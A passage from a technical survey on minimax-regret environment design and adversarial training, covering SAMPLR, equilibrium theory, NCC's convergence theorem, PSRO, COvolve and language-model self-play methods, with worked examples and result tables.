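Their own method, SAMPLR (Sample-Matched PLR), keeps the icy roads but changes what the agent learns from them. At each step of a replayed level:

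1. The agent chooses an action from what it has observed so far.
2. A belief model draws a state that is plausible given those observations and the real frequency of ice.
3. A second simulator applies the agent's action in that state.
4. The agent learns from the reward and next state that this simulator produces, while the original episode continues on the icy road.

The car therefore often trains in situations caused by ice, such as sliding towards the edge of a bend, but it learns from outcomes that occur at realistic frequencies. Jiang and colleagues prove that at equilibrium the agent acts nearly optimally, given realistic beliefs, on the trajectories that arise on every level, however rare the level is. Training on the real distribution guarantees this only on average. A mistake that reduces the return by 1 on one level in a thousand lowers the average by just 0.001, so the agent may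 never correct it.

SAMPLR needs a simulator that can reset to any state, and it needs the true frequencies of the hidden parameters. The usual premise of minimax regret is that nobody knows how likely the levels are, so the second requirement departs from it. SAMPLR suits a developer who knows how common ice is but not which roads the car will drive on.

Jiang and colleagues first tested the problem in a game where the agent crosses up to eight rooms, kicking open locked doors, and then eats an apple or a banana. The apple is correct 70% of the time and gives a reward of 3, while the banana is correct 30% of the time and gives a reward of 10. The agent can't tell which is correct, so it should always eat the banana, which earns 3.0 on average, compared with 2.1 for the apple. Robust PLR kept switching the correct fruit to raise regret, and its agents did worst. Agents trained with domain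 randomisation levelled off at a return of about 1.0 because they struggled to get through the rooms. Naive grounding, which is equivalent to SAMPLR in this game, produced agents that solved more complex layouts.

The second test added invisible ice to the car-racing game. In training, about 6% of the track was icy on average. The table gives average returns on the Formula 1 tracks over 10 runs.

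| Ice on the test tracks | Domain randomisation | Robust PLR | Naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

SAMPLR matched naive grounding at realistic levels of ice and did better at higher levels, with statistically significant gains from 40% upwards. Robust PLR was worst throughout. Ice-free tracks allow higher returns and so higher regret, which led Robust PLR to train the agent on less ice than domain randomisation did. A curriculum can therefore make an agent too optimistic, as well as too cautious as in the self-driving example. SAMPLR had the advantage of a belief model that used the exact probabilities of ice, and the experiment does not measure the errors a learned model would make.

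A shifted training distribution can also hurt test performance in other environments. *DRED* (2024) reports that adaptive sampling failed to improve test scores in three of 16 Procgen games. In one of them, Miner, the agent trained with adaptive sampling did as well on its own training distribution as one trained with uniform sampling. Adding training levels did not raise its test scores, which *DRED* attributes to the difference between the training and test distributions.

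SAMPLR does not solve regret stagnation, because it assumes that every level with a positive probability in reality also appears in training. An adversary that generates only T-mazes violates this assumption. ReMiDi does not account for how often levels occur in reality. If the goal is on the left in 90% of real T-mazes, a ReMiDi agent still turns each way half the time and gets an average return of 0. An agent with SAMPLR's objective always turns left and averages 0.8, but has a regret of 2 whenever the goal is on the right.

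## Whether training reaches an equilibrium

The guarantees described so far hold only if the players reach an equilibrium. Dennis and colleagues' success theorem, the equilibrium result for robust PLR and the refinement by Beukman and colleagues all describe the policy that training would produce if it converged. Recent accounts, including Samvelyan's and the one in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, depend on the same condition.

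At least one published run did not converge to an equilibrium. In the car-racing experiment, the antagonist beat the protagonist on the circular track, but by PAIRED's Theorem 10, the antagonist cannot beat the protagonist on any level at equilibrium.

### Circling the solution

The simplest way to train two opponents is gradient descent-ascent. At each step, the player who wants a low value of f moves its parameters slightly downhill, and the player who wants a high value moves its own slightly uphill. Take f(x, y) = xy, where x belongs to the minimiser and y to the maximiser. The solution is x = y = 0, where neither player can gain by moving alone. If both move at once with step size η, then

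x′ = x − ηy and y′ = y + ηx

Squaring and adding these makes the cross terms cancel:

x′² + y′² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²)

Every step therefore takes the players further from the solution, however small η is. With η = 0.1, they spiral outwards and are 1.64 times as far away after 100 steps.

The hidden-goal game has the same form. If the agent goes left with probability ½ + a and the adversary hides the goal there with probability ½ + b, the expected return is ½ + 2ab. Probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, so the spiral ends at the boundary, with the agent chasing the goal from one arm to the other. *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems* (Lin, Jin and Jordan, 2019) notes that the players' average strategies can converge in such games even when their latest strategies diverge. This helps little with a neural network, because averaging its weights over training does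 not average its behaviour.

A small penalty on the maximiser can stop the spiral. With f(x, y) = xy − (α/2)y², the second update becomes y′ = y + η(x − αy). For α below 2, the squared distance changes by a factor of 1 − ηα + η² per step on average, so the players converge if η is smaller than α. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.5, the distance falls to about 13% of its starting value in 100 steps. With the same η and α = 0.05, the players still spiral outwards because α is smaller than η.

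The penalty smooths the adversary's best reply. Without it, and with y limited to the range from −1 to 1, the best reply jumps from −1 to 1 as x passes 0, and the minimiser's worst case is |x|, which has a kink at the solution. With the penalty, the best reply near the solution is x/α, which changes gradually, and the worst case is x²/(2α), which is smooth and still has its minimum at 0. The penalised objective is strongly concave in y, meaning that it curves downwards in y by at least a fixed amount everywhere.

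### Neural networks and the order of play

A function is convex if a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph, and concave if the line never passes above it. If f is convex in the minimiser's variables and concave in the maximiser's, variants of gradient descent-ascent can find a Nash equilibrium efficiently. A finite game with mixed strategies meets this condition because the expected payoff is linear in each player's probabilities. Dennis and colleagues analysed a game of this kind.

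In practice, though, PAIRED adjusts the weights of neural networks. Monette and colleagues point out that this makes the objective nonconvex in the agent's weights and nonconcave in the generator's. For example, even if two sets of weights each produce an agent that solves most mazes, the weights halfway between them may produce one that solves none.

Without convexity and concavity, it can matter who moves first. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, give the example f(x, y) = sin(x + y). Whoever moves second can set the sum x + y to anything, so

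min over x of (max over y) = 1, but max over y of (min over x) = −1

No pair (x, y) is a Nash equilibrium. The minimiser can gain by moving when the sine is 1, the maximiser can when it is −1, and both can when it is in between. Small moves are enough, so the game has no local equilibrium either.

### Stackelberg and first-order Nash equilibria

Jin and colleagues argue that many machine learning problems are sequential. For example, a developer picks an image classifier, and an attacker who has seen it then picks noise to fool it. Environment design has the same order if the developer wants a worst-case guarantee, because the finished agent has to cope with whatever level comes next.

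A Stackelberg equilibrium is the solution of a sequential game. The first player picks x to minimise

φ(x) = max over y of f(x, y)

and the second player picks the best reply. If f is regret and y can stand for any level, φ(x) is the agent's largest regret. The first player's choice is then a minimax regret policy among those that the network can represent. In a zero-sum game, every Nash equilibrium is also a Stackelberg equilibrium, but the reverse is false.

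Finding either kind of equilibrium is NP-hard in general, so researchers often settle for a weaker one. *Solving a Class of Non-Convex Min-Max Games Using Iterative First Order Methods* (Nouiehed, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2019) uses the first-order Nash equilibrium, where neither player's gradient gives a direction of improvement within its constraints. In the ε-approximate version, each player may still have such a direction, but with a slope of at most ε. *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (2025) describes this as perhaps the most natural solution that always exists.

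| Solution | Condition | Existence in pure strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | Neither player gains by any change of its own | Can fail, as with sin(x + y) |
| Stackelberg | x has the best worst case, and y is a best reply to it | Guaranteed if f is continuous and the players' options form closed, bounded sets |
| First-order Nash | Neither player's gradient shows a way to improve | Guaranteed if f is smooth and the sets are also convex |

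The first-order condition can hold where both players are doing badly. In an example from Nouiehed and colleagues, the payoff is −x² + y² + 4xy, with x between −1 and 1 and y between −2 and 2. The only first-order Nash equilibrium is (0, 0). But if y stays at 0, any move by the minimiser lowers the payoff, and if x stays at 0, any move by the maximiser raises it. Each player has made the worst possible choice against the other, even though both gradients are zero. The payoff at this point is 0, but the maximiser could raise it to 4 by moving to y = 2, so a low payoff at a first-order Nash equilibrium does not imply a low worst-case payoff.

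### Limits on any training method

In ordinary minimisation, each sufficiently small step downhill lowers the function, so the process can't return to where it started. Two opponents have no such shared measure of progress. Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, link this to the cycling often seen in practice. They proved that finding even an approximate first-order Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game, for which no fast algorithm is known. A 2021 proof applied only when one player's choice restricted the other's. The new proof applies even when each player can freely set each of its variables between 0 and 1.

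*Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) removed the remaining assumption that PPAD problems are hard. Its result applies to any algorithm that, like training, learns about f only by querying its value or gradient at chosen points. The number of queries such an algorithm needs grows exponentially with the number of variables or with 1/ε. For minimisation alone, about 1/ε² queries are enough to find an approximate stationary point. *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (2026) shows that the min-max problem stays hard, in a weaker sense, with only two variables.

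These worst-case results rule out a method that is efficient on every nonconvex-nonconcave game, so a proof of fast convergence has to use some special structure of the game. They don't imply that training a maze agent is equally hard, and they leave open whether training converges slowly. The convergence proof by So and colleagues covers only convex-concave objectives with exact best replies, and their driving and robotics experiments had neither. Their method still reached the solution on a small function that was not convex-concave, even with very rough best replies.

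### A faster adversary

If the game is concave for the adversary, which is the maximiser, training can behave like ordinary minimisation even when the game is nonconvex for the minimiser. Lin and colleagues studied such games using two-timescale training, which gives the maximiser a much larger step size. If the minimiser moves slowly, the maximiser's best reply also moves slowly, so the maximiser can stay close to it. The minimiser's gradient is then nearly the gradient of φ, its worst-case loss, so following that gradient approximately minimises φ.

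Strong concavity helps because it keeps the best reply from jumping, which the method depends on. If gradients come from random samples, the bound on the number of samples grows as 1/ε⁴ with strong concavity and as 1/ε⁸ with concavity alone. In tests on image classifiers trained against adversarial noise, two-timescale training outperformed a method that gave the adversary 20 steps for every step of the classifier.

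### NCC

Monette and colleagues redesigned the environment game to fit this theory. Their method, NCC (for "nonconvex-concave"), has no generator network. The adversary instead controls a list of probabilities, y, one for each of the N levels in a buffer. If s is the list of the agent's scores on those levels, such as its regret, and x stands for the agent's weights, the game is

min over x of ( max over y of yᵀs + αH(y) )

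where yᵀs is the average score under y and H(y) = −Σ yᵢ log yᵢ is the entropy of y. The average score is linear in y, and the entropy term makes the objective strongly concave. ADD used the same entropy term, but its generator is a neural network, so the objective is not concave in what training adjusts.

Each round has four steps:

1. NCC draws training levels according to y.
2. It scores the current agent on every level in the buffer.
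3. The agent's weights take one small gradient step towards higher return on the training levels.
4. The probabilities take a larger step towards a higher value of yᵀs + αH(y). NCC then projects the result back to the nearest valid list of probabilities.

Suppose the buffer has three equally likely levels with regrets of 0.6, 0.3 and 0. With a step size of 0.1, one update changes their probabilities from 1/3 each to about 0.363, 0.333 and 0.303. If the agent stopped learning, the level probabilities y would become proportional to exp(sᵢ/α) over many updates. With α = 0.05, the first level would then take up more than 99% of training. The gradual updates give the agent time to lower its regret on that level before the adversary concentrates on it.

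### The convergence theorem

Theorem 5.1 of Monette and colleagues needs the following assumptions:

- The buffer holds a fixed, finite set of levels, and episodes have a maximum length T. States and rewards are bounded, so no return exceeds some R* in size.
- The agent gives every action a probability of at least ζ, and the probabilities change smoothly with its weights. L limits how fast they change, and K limits how fast that rate changes. A network with bounded weights and smooth activation functions satisfies this.
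- The adversary gives every level a probability of at least ξ.
- The score is regret or negative return, which keeps the game zero-sum apart from the entropy term.
- The gradient estimates are correct on average, and each uses enough episodes. The number needed grows as 1/ε².

The agent's step size must be of order α²/ℓ³ and the adversary's of order 1/ℓ, where ℓ bounds how quickly the gradients can change:

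ℓ = (T R*/ζ)(TL² + K + L²/ζ + 2TL) + α/ξ

The theorem then states that NCC finds weights x* at which the gradient of the worst case, max over y of f(x, y), is smaller than ε. The number of rounds is at most of order

Δℓ³/(α²ε²) + 2ℓ³/(αε⁴)

where Δ is how far the worst case at the start of training lies above its value for an optimal policy. The theorem by Lin and colleagues on which the proof relies has ε² in the second term as well, so the printed bound is looser than it needs to be.

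These numbers are far too large to guide training. With T = 250, R* = L = K = 1, ζ = 0.01 and α = 0.05 as before, ℓ is about 21 million. Even with ε = 0.1 and Δ = 1, the first term alone exceeds 10^26 rounds, ignoring constant factors. The theorem also requires the adversary's step size to be about 10^17 times the agent's, while the step sizes listed for the experiments in mazes and in XLand-Minigrid differ by a factor of 100. The theorem is still useful because it shows that the redesigned game has a form in which training can provably converge.

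### What a stationary policy guarantees

A small gradient means only that slight changes to the weights would barely improve the agent's worst case. An agent that almost never reaches a goal can meet this condition, because slight changes to its weights hardly affect its return. So the theorem does not guarantee a minimax regret policy, or even a good one. Ordinary reinforcement learning with neural networks has the same limitation.

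The result also applies to the best iterate, meaning that some policy during training meets the condition, though the final one may not. In Lin and colleagues' version, the algorithm returns a policy picked at random from the whole run. They note that in practice people usually stop training when the learning curve levels off. Monette and colleagues leave convergence of the final policy to future work.

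The adversary can easily compute its best reply to a stationary policy because the objective is strongly concave in y. The policy and this reply form an approximate first-order Nash equilibrium, and they also meet a stricter condition. *Convergence Analysis of Randomized SGDA under NC-PL Condition for Stochastic Minimax Optimization* (2023) distinguishes Nash-type stationary points, where both gradients vanish, from Stackelberg-type ones, where y is a best reply and the gradient of the worst case vanishes. NCC's theorem gives an approximate version of the second type, which rules out cases like (0, 0) above, where the adversary had a much better reply.

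The entropy term also changes what the agent is minimising. Leaving aside the minimum probability ξ, the value of the adversary's best reply satisfies

max sᵢ ≤ max over y of ( yᵀs + αH(y) ) ≤ max sᵢ + α log N

With N = 4,000 and α = 0.05, the difference can be as large as 0.41, in a maze game where regret can't exceed 1. Suppose one policy has a regret of 0.4 on a single level and none on the other 3,999, while another has a regret of 0.1 on every level. The second is better under minimax regret, but the first is better under NCC's objective, which is lower for the first (about 0.44) than for the second (about 0.51). A smaller α would fix this, but it would also weaken the strong concavity and raise the bound on the number of rounds.

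Finally, the theorem shares the limit of other buffer methods: it covers only the stored levels, here 4,000 out of more than 10^47.

### The practical version

Monette and colleagues found that following the theory exactly made agents perform worse, so the version they recommend departs from it in several ways:

| | Theory | Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's update | One step with REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method | PPO, a more elaborate method that can reuse each batch several times |
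| Levels in the buffer | Fixed | Fixed or changing |
| Step sizes | Fixed in advance | Set by an adaptive optimiser |
| Score | Regret or negative return | Any |
| Network | Smooth activation functions | Any |

A changing buffer, like PLR's, lets the agent train on far more levels, but it keeps changing the game the adversary is trying to solve. Monette and colleagues state in their summary that the practical version of their method does not provably converge. The theoretical version was still competitive in mazes.

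They also extended learnability beyond levels that end in success or failure. Because p(1 − p) is a variance, one could score any level by how much the agent's return varies. But in several environments the agent's return also varied a lot on levels where it did very badly. Generalised learnability therefore reduces the score of levels whose average return is far from that of the buffer as a whole:

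score = σ_θ × N(μ_θ | μ, σ²)

Here μ_θ and σ_θ are the mean and standard deviation of the agent's returns on level θ, μ and σ² are the mean and variance of these averages across the buffer, and N is the normal density. If the buffer has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, a level with an average return of 0.1 keeps 14% of the weight of a level with an average of 0.5. "Intermediate difficulty" therefore means average difficulty for the buffer, and if the agent fails on nearly every level, the favoured levels will be ones it nearly always fails. The score also assumes deterministic environments, because otherwise luck would make a level look worth learning.

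With this score the game is no longer zero-sum, so the theorem would not apply even with a fixed buffer.

### Results in three environments

Monette and colleagues compared NCC with domain randomisation, PLR and SFL, using ten seeds per method. They left out JaxNav because nearly every method does well on it with one robot, and using several robots would make the optimisation harder.

In Minigrid, the standard maze environment, agents trained on mazes with 60 walls. NCC improved the average solve rate on unseen mazes, though the methods' learning curves overlapped heavily. NCC with exact regret had a much clearer lead on the worst levels, as measured by CVaR. PLR used MaxMC in this comparison because Monette and colleagues saw no improvement when they gave PLR exact regret. So NCC's lead seems to come from how it uses regret, not only from having its exact value.

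NCC improved the average solve rate most in XLand-Minigrid, but only with learnability as the score. The settings listed for this environment have α = 0, which removes the strong concavity that the theorem requires, so the convergence guarantee does not explain the improvement.

In the survival game Craftax, NCC with generalised learnability beat PLR with MaxMC, previously the strongest method of this kind in that game. But SFL did about as well as NCC when it also used generalised learnability, so the score probably accounts for most of the gain. A fixed buffer of levels worked better than a changing one, perhaps because random Craftax levels come from the same distribution as the test levels and most are already useful.

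NCC has to keep scoring its whole buffer, which made runs moderately longer. With learnability as the score, a run took about 3.5 hours in XLand-Minigrid, compared with 2.8 for PLR and 9.3 for SFL. In Craftax it took 5.6 hours, compared with 3.4 for PLR and 4.5 for SFL. The Minigrid times are not comparable because NCC ran on different hardware from the other methods.

These tests show that treating the adversary as a learned distribution over stored levels can produce more robust agents, but they don't measure whether the players had reached an equilibrium. The theoretical version also performed well on mazes, which suggests that its restrictions need not hurt performance much, at least in a simple environment.

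### Later convergence results

Work since NCC has extended such guarantees mainly to related problems. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that gradient descent-ascent converges to a stationary point when the adversary chooses the agent's utility function and the objective is strongly concave in that choice. It guarantees a global solution only in a tabular setting with a known model of the environment, where the algorithm avoids the nonconvexity of policy weights by directly adjusting how often the agent visits each state and takes each action.

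*Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives a bound for the final policy, which NCC lacks. Its algorithm uses two loops, so that before each agent update, the adversary trains until it is within a set tolerance of its best reply. This tolerance shrinks over time. The bound assumes exact gradients. When the gradients come from samples, the paper bounds only the average over training.

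Replacing the minimax objective with a shared one can also make training converge. *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025) updates both the model and the distribution of environments to minimise a single loss. Their gradients shrink at a known rate, for the same reason as in ordinary minimisation. But because the distribution is also adjusted to lower the loss, it isn't pushed towards environments where the model fails, so the result gives no worst-case guarantee.

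Monette and colleagues list the changing buffer and scores such as learnability as open problems, and none of these later results solves them for neural network agents. A developer can avoid the difficulty by limiting the game to a finite list of levels and trained policies, because linear programming can solve the resulting payoff matrix exactly.

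## Populations of environments and policies, and language models as designers

A payoff matrix of this kind can grow as training continues. The developer keeps every policy and level training has produced, records the return of each policy on each level, and solves the matrix for a mixed equilibrium. Training then only has to produce new policies and levels worth adding to the matrix.

### Mixing two policies

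Suppose that two trained policies have the following returns on two levels.

| Policy | Level 1 | Level 2 | Worst return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

An agent that must commit to one policy can guarantee at most 0.4, by choosing B. If it draws A with probability w at the start of each episode and B otherwise, its expected return is 0.4 + 0.6w on level 1 and 0.9 − 0.7w on level 2. The lower of these two returns is highest when they are equal, at w = 0.5/1.3, or about 0.385, which gives the agent an expected return of about 0.63 on either level. No other mixture of A and B guarantees more, because both policies have an expected return of about 0.63 against an adversary that picks level 1 about 54% of the time.

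The guarantee applies to the average over many episodes. An agent that draws A on level 2 still has an expected return of only 0.2 in that episode.

For larger matrices, the best mixture is the solution of a linear program:

maximise v, subject to Σᵢ pᵢ mᵢⱼ ≥ v for every level j, with every pᵢ ≥ 0 and Σᵢ pᵢ = 1

Here mᵢⱼ is the return of policy i on level j, pᵢ is the probability of drawing policy i, and v is the return that the mixture guarantees.

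### Adding best responses

The mixture's guarantee holds only for levels in the matrix. Suppose the adversary finds a level 3, where A gets 0.3 and B gets 0.5. The mixture's return there is 0.42, below the 0.63 it guaranteed before. Adding level 3 to the matrix and solving it again lowers the weight on A to 0.125 and gives a new guarantee of 0.475. In this equilibrium, the adversary plays level 1 a quarter of the time and level 3 otherwise. If the agent can learn a policy that earns more than 0.475 against that distribution, the policy is worth adding as a new row.

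The double oracle algorithm does this for both players:

1. Solve the current matrix for the agent's mixture of policies and the adversary's mixture of levels.
2. Find the best policy of all against the adversary's mixture, and the worst level of all for the agent's mixture.
3. Add both to the matrix and fill in the missing returns.
4. Repeat until neither addition improves on the current value.

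When the algorithm stops, the two mixtures are an equilibrium of the full game, because no policy or level outside the matrix would help either player. The survey *Policy Space Response Oracles* (2024) traces the method to a 2003 paper on robust planning in Markov decision processes, in which an adversary sets the costs.

In a finite game, the algorithm always stops because it can add each strategy only once. But Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that it may have to add every strategy first. This happens in rock-paper-scissors, whose only equilibrium uses all three moves. With 10^47 possible mazes, the algorithm is practical only if a small number of levels and policies come close to an equilibrium.

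Lanctot and colleagues extended double oracle to neural networks under the name policy space response oracles (PSRO). PSRO uses reinforcement learning to find approximate best responses and estimates payoffs from simulated episodes. Each player trains against a frozen mixture of opponents, so finding a best response is an ordinary learning problem, without the cycling that can occur when both sides learn at once. PSRO also allows rules other than double oracle's for choosing the mixture. It becomes iterated best response if each player responds only to the newest opponent, and fictitious play if each responds equally to all earlier opponents.

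According to *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022), the PSRO mixture can become more exploitable from one round to the next, meaning a best-responding opponent could gain more against it. The paper's exact algorithm, anytime double oracle, prevents this. *Game-Theoretic Robust Reinforcement Learning Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (2023) notes that PSRO can be much faster than other methods in some games but can take exponentially long in the worst case.

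### Regret in the payoff matrix

The payoff can also be regret. Xu, Perrault and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security*, used it to plan ranger patrols, with a simulator built from poaching records from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda. Rangers divide limited patrol effort among one-kilometre squares, and the return is the amount of wildlife left at the end. The adversary sets unknown parameters that describe how attractive each square is to poachers.

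The MIRROR method trains the adversary's parameters together with an alternative policy that takes those parameters as input and does well under them. This gives the adversary and the alternative policy the coordination and shared information that PAIRED's adversary and antagonist lack, so the regret estimate can come closer to the true regret.

Xu and colleagues prove that MIRROR finds a mixture within ε of minimax regret in a finite number of rounds if the game is finite, or if its payoffs are continuous and each player's options form a closed, bounded set. The proof assumes exact best responses. In practice, a policy trained for one set of parameters sometimes did worse on that set than a policy trained for another, so its training had not found the best response. MIRROR therefore also adds policies trained on slightly altered parameters. A bad addition takes some computing time but can't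 worsen the solution of the matrix.

Xu and colleagues ran MIRROR for at most 10 rounds and measured regret against the best policy that any of the compared methods found, so the true regret may be higher than reported. MIRROR had the lowest maximum regret in every setting, including parks of 25 to 100 squares, and its lead grew as the rangers planned further ahead. *Beyond Bayesian Nash* (2026) develops a related double oracle method for team games such as capture the flag, where only one team knows which version of the game it is in.

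### Comparing payoffs near equilibrium

If two adversaries have different payoffs and one produces a better agent, the cause may be the payoff or more successful training. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* reduces this uncertainty by using PSRO to bring each game close to equilibrium before comparing the agents.

One test was Lava World, where an agent on a small platform searches for a goal it can't see. The agent loses 1 point per step, for up to 20 steps, and stepping into the surrounding lava ends the episode with a penalty of 15. The adversary can place the goal in the lava. When it was rewarded for low agent return, it always did so, and the agent learned to jump in immediately to avoid the step penalties from searching. Domain randomisation had the same result, because most possible goal positions were in the lava.

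With regret as the payoff, the adversary mostly chose goals on the platform, but the agent's worst return on those goals was lower than under the paper's own method, FARR. FARR heavily penalises the adversary for any level where a specially trained agent can't achieve a return of −10. The result is unsurprising because the test measured the worst return over reachable goals, which is what FARR optimises. FARR also needs a separate agent for every candidate level to check whether it is feasible.

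### COvolve

In COvolve, by Sygkounas and colleagues, a language model takes over the search for new policies and environments. The main experiments used GPT-5.2, and each round has four steps:

1. The model writes several modified versions of an existing policy. COvolve keeps the one that does best in the newest environment.
2. Every policy plays 100 episodes in every environment, and the average success rates fill the payoff matrix.
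3. Linear programming finds the mixture of policies with the highest worst-case success rate.
4. The model receives the policies' code and their weights in the mixture, and writes several modified versions of the newest environment. COvolve keeps the one where the mixture succeeds least often.

The first step differs from double oracle, which looks for a policy that does well against the adversary's whole mixture of environments. COvolve keeps whichever candidate does best in the newest environment, so it may discard one that does well across many environments and would have improved the mixture of policies. The proof that double oracle reaches an equilibrium therefore doesn't apply to COvolve, even if the language model always wrote the best possible program.

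Sygkounas and colleagues supplied hand-written checks for each domain to rule out unsolvable environments. In MiniGrid mazes, a search checks whether the agent can reach the goal, taking locked doors and keys into account, and the program redraws the layout up to 1,000 times if it can't. In PyGame, a flat arena where a disc moves between rectangular obstacles, the check enlarges the obstacles by the disc's radius and looks for a clear route.

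Environments in CARLA, a driving simulator, are harder to check than mazes because other road users move. Sygkounas and colleagues told the language model to leave at least one feasible way to drive and banned oversized vehicles, and the environments include code that gets stalled traffic moving. These precautions make impossible situations less likely, but they are much weaker evidence that an environment can be solved than a route search is for a maze.

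The environments became steadily more complex. Mazes grew from empty rooms to dense layouts with several locked doors, and PyGame arenas gained narrow corridors and long detours. The streets in CARLA were quiet at first and later full of pedestrians and erratic drivers. In one case, the model placed a parked car beside the road to confuse the policy.

Sygkounas and colleagues compared the equilibrium mixture with two simpler choices, keeping only the latest policy and drawing equally from all policies so far. The latest policy lost some ability in earlier environments, while the mixture kept its performance across the whole collection. This evidence comes from one main run and a second with a different seed, because each run creates its own environments and averaging across runs would mix different tests.

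In the main MiniGrid run, the latest policy had the highest average success of any single policy. A mixture's average success cannot exceed that of its best member, so in this run the mixture could improve on the latest policy only in worst-case success. That is still useful because COvolve is meant to protect worst-case performance.

The next table gives the average scores on standard environments that COvolve had not generated, with 100 episodes for each of two seeds.

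| Test environment | Latest policy | Equal mixture | Equilibrium mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid, six rooms | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| MiniGrid, door and key | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| MiniGrid, locked room | 1.00 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| CARLA, a different town | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.71 |

The MiniGrid tests were much easier than the mazes COvolve generated, so they can't show whether the equilibrium mixture is better than the latest policy. The equilibrium mixture scored higher in CARLA, but the gap of 0.09 is small for two seeds whose results varied by 0.05 to 0.09. The case against the equal mixture is stronger. That mixture keeps giving weight to early policies written for nearly empty streets.

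The curriculum helped the language model, which failed when it had to write a policy for the hardest environment in each domain without seeing the intermediate ones. GPT-4.1, a weaker model, wrote simpler environments and worse policies, though the mixture still did better than the latest policy.

Standard reinforcement learning did far worse than the programs. In the first MiniGrid environment, two common algorithms solved 12% and 68.5% of episodes, and both failed in the two later environments tested. In PyGame, the better algorithm's success rate fell from 88% in the first environment to 0% in the hardest. But this comparison favours the language model, which received written rules for doors and keys and could already write standard planning algorithms. Its best MiniGrid policy is a route planner that searches over positions, keys and doors and replans at every step. The neural networks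 had to learn all of this from occasional rewards.

As with level buffers, COvolve's equilibrium covers only the environments generated so far, and each new one is only the hardest of a few candidates. The success rates in the matrix are also estimates. With 100 episodes, a measured success rate of 0.5 has a standard error of 0.05, so the linear program can give too much weight to a policy that was lucky. Sygkounas and colleagues suggest minimax regret as a future replacement for their hand-written limits on difficulty.

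By contrast, *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* chooses levels by learnability rather than looking for the worst case. A language model modifies levels that the agent solves at least half the time but whose existing variants the agent solves less than a quarter of the time. The only check on a new level is a short trial run to see whether the code works. An impossible level can pass this check, but the agent's low success rate on it then keeps the language model from using it as the basis for others. Agents trained this way had a 17% higher average return in Craftax than those trained with the strongest competing method, and they sometimes won late-game fights that agents from earlier methods never won. A fifth of their training always took place in the full game, which limited how far the curriculum could drift from it.

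### Language models that train on each other's tasks

In other work, the language model is the agent being trained. A level is a question or instruction, a policy is a way of answering, and the return is a score for the answer. A second model, or the same model with a different prompt, proposes the tasks. It is much harder to tell whether a task is possible in this setting, because an open-ended request has no equivalent of a route search.

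In asymmetric self-play, a method used earlier in robotics, a proposer earns a reward when the solver fails its task. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) adapts this method to language models that set and answer questions on a given topic. In *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games*, Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained an adversarial model to write prompts that expose a defending model's weaknesses. The defending model then learned to answer these prompts better, using scores from a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer.

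In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) use an explicit minimax objective, with one language model acting as both challenger and solver. The challenger writes instructions, and the solver writes several answers to each. A reward model scores the answers. The solver learns to raise the score, and the challenger's payoff is the negative of the average score. A penalty for diverging from the original model discourages the challenger from writing meaningless text.

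This payoff gives the challenger a reason to make impossible requests, just as a minimax adversary has a reason to build mazes with no route to the goal. After 1,000 iterations, one request was for a working submarine that could dive to 100 metres using only the air in a scuba tank. In some experiments, the game eventually degenerated. With one reward model, for instance, the solver answered most requests in Python code, whether or not that helped. Kuba and colleagues therefore had the original model rate the quality of each exchange and added this rating to both players' payoffs. Training became more stable, but the game was no longer zero-sum.

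The experiments compared answers from trained versions of a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with those of the untrained model on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. The zero-sum version won 40.1% of comparisons, the version with quality ratings 40.6%, and ordinary reinforcement learning on existing instructions 40.9%. The untrained model would win a third of comparisons with itself, because ties count separately. All three methods improved the model by about seven points, and the differences between them are too small to rank them. Self-play did about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning without using any training instructions.

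### Regret for prompts

*Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts* (Ye, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) uses minimax regret because an adversary that minimises return may produce prompts from which the model can't learn. Its method, eva, estimates regret from several answers to the same prompt by subtracting either the worst or the average reward-model score from the best, depending on the training algorithm. If four answers score 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, the estimate is 0.6 with the worst score and 0.35 with the average.

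To create new prompts, eva samples prompts with high estimated regret and has a language model write variations on them, much as ACCEL edits mazes. It does not train the prompt writer by gradient ascent on the regret estimate, which Ye and colleagues expected to be unstable. Like ADD's estimate, eva's is zero whenever all the answers are equally bad.

Ye and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B and tested it on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts. After one round of training with a standard algorithm, the model's win rate was 51.6%. The next table shows the effect of a second round using prompts obtained in different ways.

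| Prompts for the second round | Win rate |
|---|---|
| New prompts, mostly written by people | 59.8% |
| High-regret prompts, without rewriting | 55.3% |
| Rewritten prompts, chosen uniformly | 57.5% |
| Rewritten prompts, chosen by variance of scores | 54.8% |
| Rewritten prompts, chosen by estimated regret | 60.1% |
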